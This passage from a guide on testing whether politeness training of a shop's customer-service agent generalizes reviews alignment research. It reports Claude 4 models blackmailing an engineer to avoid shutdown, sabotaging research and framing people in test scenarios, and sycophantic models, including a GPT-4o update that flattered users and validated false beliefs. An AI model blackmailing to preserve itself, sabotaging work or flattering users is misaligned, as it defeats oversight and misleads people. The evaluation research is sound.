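| Abusive customers | 100 real messages with insults, and a calm rewrite of each | Ratings of the replies to the two versions |
| Long conversations | People play customers whose problem stays unsolved for 20 turns | Ratings of turns 1, 10 and 20, each read with what came before |
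| Other languages | The ordinary messages, rewritten by native speakers | Ratings by customers who speak the language, for the agent and for an employee who speaks it too |
| Politeness against the task | Customers who are wrong about the return period, demand a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or need a safety warning | Politeness ratings, and whether the answer is correct |
| Unfamiliar work | The agent writes to a courier or supplier instead of a customer | The staff's answers to the four yes-or-no questions |

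The old agent takes every test too. If both agents get worse when customers insult them, the training neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

Comparing the gains in two situations takes more data than measuring the gain in one. With 300 customers and 100 messages, the gain in one situation has a standard error of about 0.08 points. The difference between two such gains, each measured with its own customers and messages, has a standard error of about 0.11. The shop would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32, so it would probably notice if the gain fell from 0.9 with ordinary customers to 0.6 with abusive ones.

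Long conversations are harder to match, because what a customer writes next depends on what the agent has said. The shop can assign people to the two agents at random and accept that their conversations will differ. It could instead give both agents the same first 19 turns and rate only the twentieth, but then each agent would be continuing a conversation it hadn't influenced.

### Training on the test

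If a test shows that the agent is rude to abusive customers, the obvious fix is to train it on thousands of abusive messages. Its score on that test will probably rise, but the engineers will then need a different test to find out whether the agent has improved more generally.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a different quality, ethical conduct. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was that most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own and used tools.

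They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
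| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training look equally good on these scenarios alone. The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behavior and doesn't resemble the training scenarios. Training on scenarios similar to the test scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, fits the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

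The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

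These are one company's results, mostly from its small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The automated audit can also miss problems. But the design is worth copying. The shop can train on abusive messages as long as it keeps at least one other difficult situation, such as the letters to couriers, out of training and out of every decision about training.

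The test plan should also cover the agent's name, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in the sabotage scenario when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. If the shop plans to run the same agent under another name for a second brand, it should repeat some of the tests under that name.

### How far a trained character spreads

Success like this is not the norm. In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic's encouraging results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

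OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports a negative result. Before its final training, a model received extra documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Which kind it received made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests. The model, documents and tests all differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they mean a developer can't assume that training will transfer to new situations just because a similar method worked elsewhere.

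It may be possible to predict transfer from a few measurements. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained language models to show a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared there and in other domains. Across many training settings, and even across model families, the two rates followed roughly this rule:

z(rate elsewhere) = a + b × z(rate in training domain)

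Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose a is −1 and b is 1. A model that shows the persona 84% of the time in training conversations would show it 50% of the time elsewhere, and one that reaches 98% in training conversations would reach about 84% elsewhere. Small gains near 100% in training conversations would then bring much larger gains elsewhere.

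Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Training only the later layers of the network could change the slope, so that unsafe behavior stayed strong in the training domain but spread less beyond it. The shop could make a similar plot for its own saved copies of the model, with the share of polite replies to ordinary customers on one axis and to abusive customers on the other. It is not yet known whether politeness follows such a line.

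A trained trait sometimes spreads to situations where it is unwanted. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be sycophantic in one domain also agreed too readily about health, careers and car maintenance. The shop wants its agent to stay polite to abusive customers, but it doesn't want a friendly tone to soften a warning about a battery that may catch fire.

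### What warmth cost

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested whether a change of tone affects the content of a model's answers. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite each of its replies to be warmer without changing the facts. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies. An automatic measure and human ratings both showed that the models had become warmer. The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

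Warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, with increases from 4.9 percentage points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The researchers also added a personal remark to the questions, or a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
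|---|---|
| No addition | 7.4 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Testing only with plain questions would have missed much of the harm from the warmth training, and standard benchmarks would have missed nearly all of it. The warm models did about as well as the originals in general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse in general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

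Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Prompting a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the most important control, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself make those three models inaccurate.

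In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that the study lacked a neutral control. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on either warm rewrites of the replies or the original replies, which served as the neutral control. On the three question sets that both studies used (trivia, misconceptions and medicine), average accuracy fell by 5.9 points after warm training and by 6.3 after neutral training. In these models, warmth explains none of the average loss on those questions, which occurred because the training conversations were a poor match for the tests.

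Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues' models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion. The only model in Ibrahim and colleagues' study that lost general knowledge had 8 billion. Small models may forget more during any training, which would hide a separate effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for open-ended answers.

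The reply's evidence on sycophancy is weaker. Before any training, the three small models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time on Shi and colleagues' test, so warmth had little room to make them worse. In a further experiment with 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, training on uniformly warm replies lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Training on replies to the same prompts with a tone suited to the subject (direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, warm for emotional support) gave higher scores in every case, and raised one model's score by 20 points. Uniform warmth itself therefore seems to have reduced honesty under pressure, even in a study meant to defend it.

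### An update that users liked

OpenAI discovered such side effects in a product that millions of people were using. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

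The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live trial seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

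Afterwards, the developer added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a launch over behavior or personality problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the live trial looks good. For some launches, it also planned an extra trial in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

User approval votes measure how many people liked an answer, and people tend to like being agreed with. With 10,000 independent votes, a developer can estimate the approval rate to within about one percentage point, but the extra precision doesn't correct for that tendency. In this case, approval had also become part of the reward, so the live trial partly measured what the model had learned to produce. There were few expert testers and their feedback was vague, but they compared the model with a written description of how it should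 behave.

Experts shouldn't always overrule users, though. People remember this case because the testers were right, and OpenAI doesn't report how often similar unease proved unfounded. At the shop, an uneasy employee should be able to delay the launch, but a blind check should decide whether the concern is justified. The employee marks the replies that seem wrong and tries to say why. Colleagues then look for that fault in 200 new replies from each agent, without knowing which agent wrote which. If they find it in 4 of the old agent's replies and 20 of the new agent's, the unease was justified, however much customers like the new agent.

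### A wrong definition or a real price?

Suppose the shop's new agent is more polite but more often gives in to customers who are wrong about the return period. The right response depends on whether the engineers defined politeness badly, trained the agent badly, or face a real trade-off between politeness and accuracy.

They can start with the written definition, whose four indicators give no credit for agreeing with the customer. If the staff score "I'm afraid it's 30 days, not 60, but I can offer you a repair" as highly as "You're right, it's 60 days", the definition is sound. If customers still rate the second reply as more polite, they are using a different idea of politeness, and a reward based on their ratings trains the agent to give in.

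The definition of warmth may be partly at fault in the warmth experiments. The instructions for rewriting replies asked for "validating" the user's feelings, and a model could easily learn to validate the user's beliefs as well. A better definition would distinguish validating feelings from validating beliefs.

*FIGS* (2026), a method for measuring sycophancy without penalizing empathy, includes pairs of replies that the shop could imitate. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other endorses whatever the user said. If customers find both equally polite, the agent can be honest without losing politeness. If they rate the honest reply lower, the difference estimates how much honesty lowers the rating.

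To find out whether the training is at fault, the engineers train another copy on the same conversations with the original, neutral replies, as Shi and colleagues did. If that copy gives in just as often, the cause is the data or the method, and changing the definition of politeness won't help. The engineers can also check whether some of the shop's employees are as polite as the agent and still follow the return policy. If so, politeness doesn't require giving in, even if this model does both.

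An unwanted side effect of training a quality can still be hard to remove from a given model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to separate warmth from sycophancy by *steering*, which means adding patterns to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The two patterns overlapped. Even after the researchers removed the sycophantic part from the warmth pattern, reducing sycophancy made the model less warm. The two traits may be linked in a model because people often link them in the text it learned from. Anyone using the model faces this tradeoff, but it isn't evidence that warmth and honesty conflict in principle.

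If every more polite version of the agent is also less accurate, the shop has to decide how much accuracy it will give up, preferably before it sees the results. An agent that answers 2,000 questions a week about deadlines and refunds would give 140 more wrong answers a week if its error rate rose by 7 percentage points. The shop may prefer an agent that is plain about deadlines and warm about broken lamps. It would then have to make a separate claim about politeness for each kind of message, and check that the agent can tell the two topics apart when an upset customer asks about both at once.
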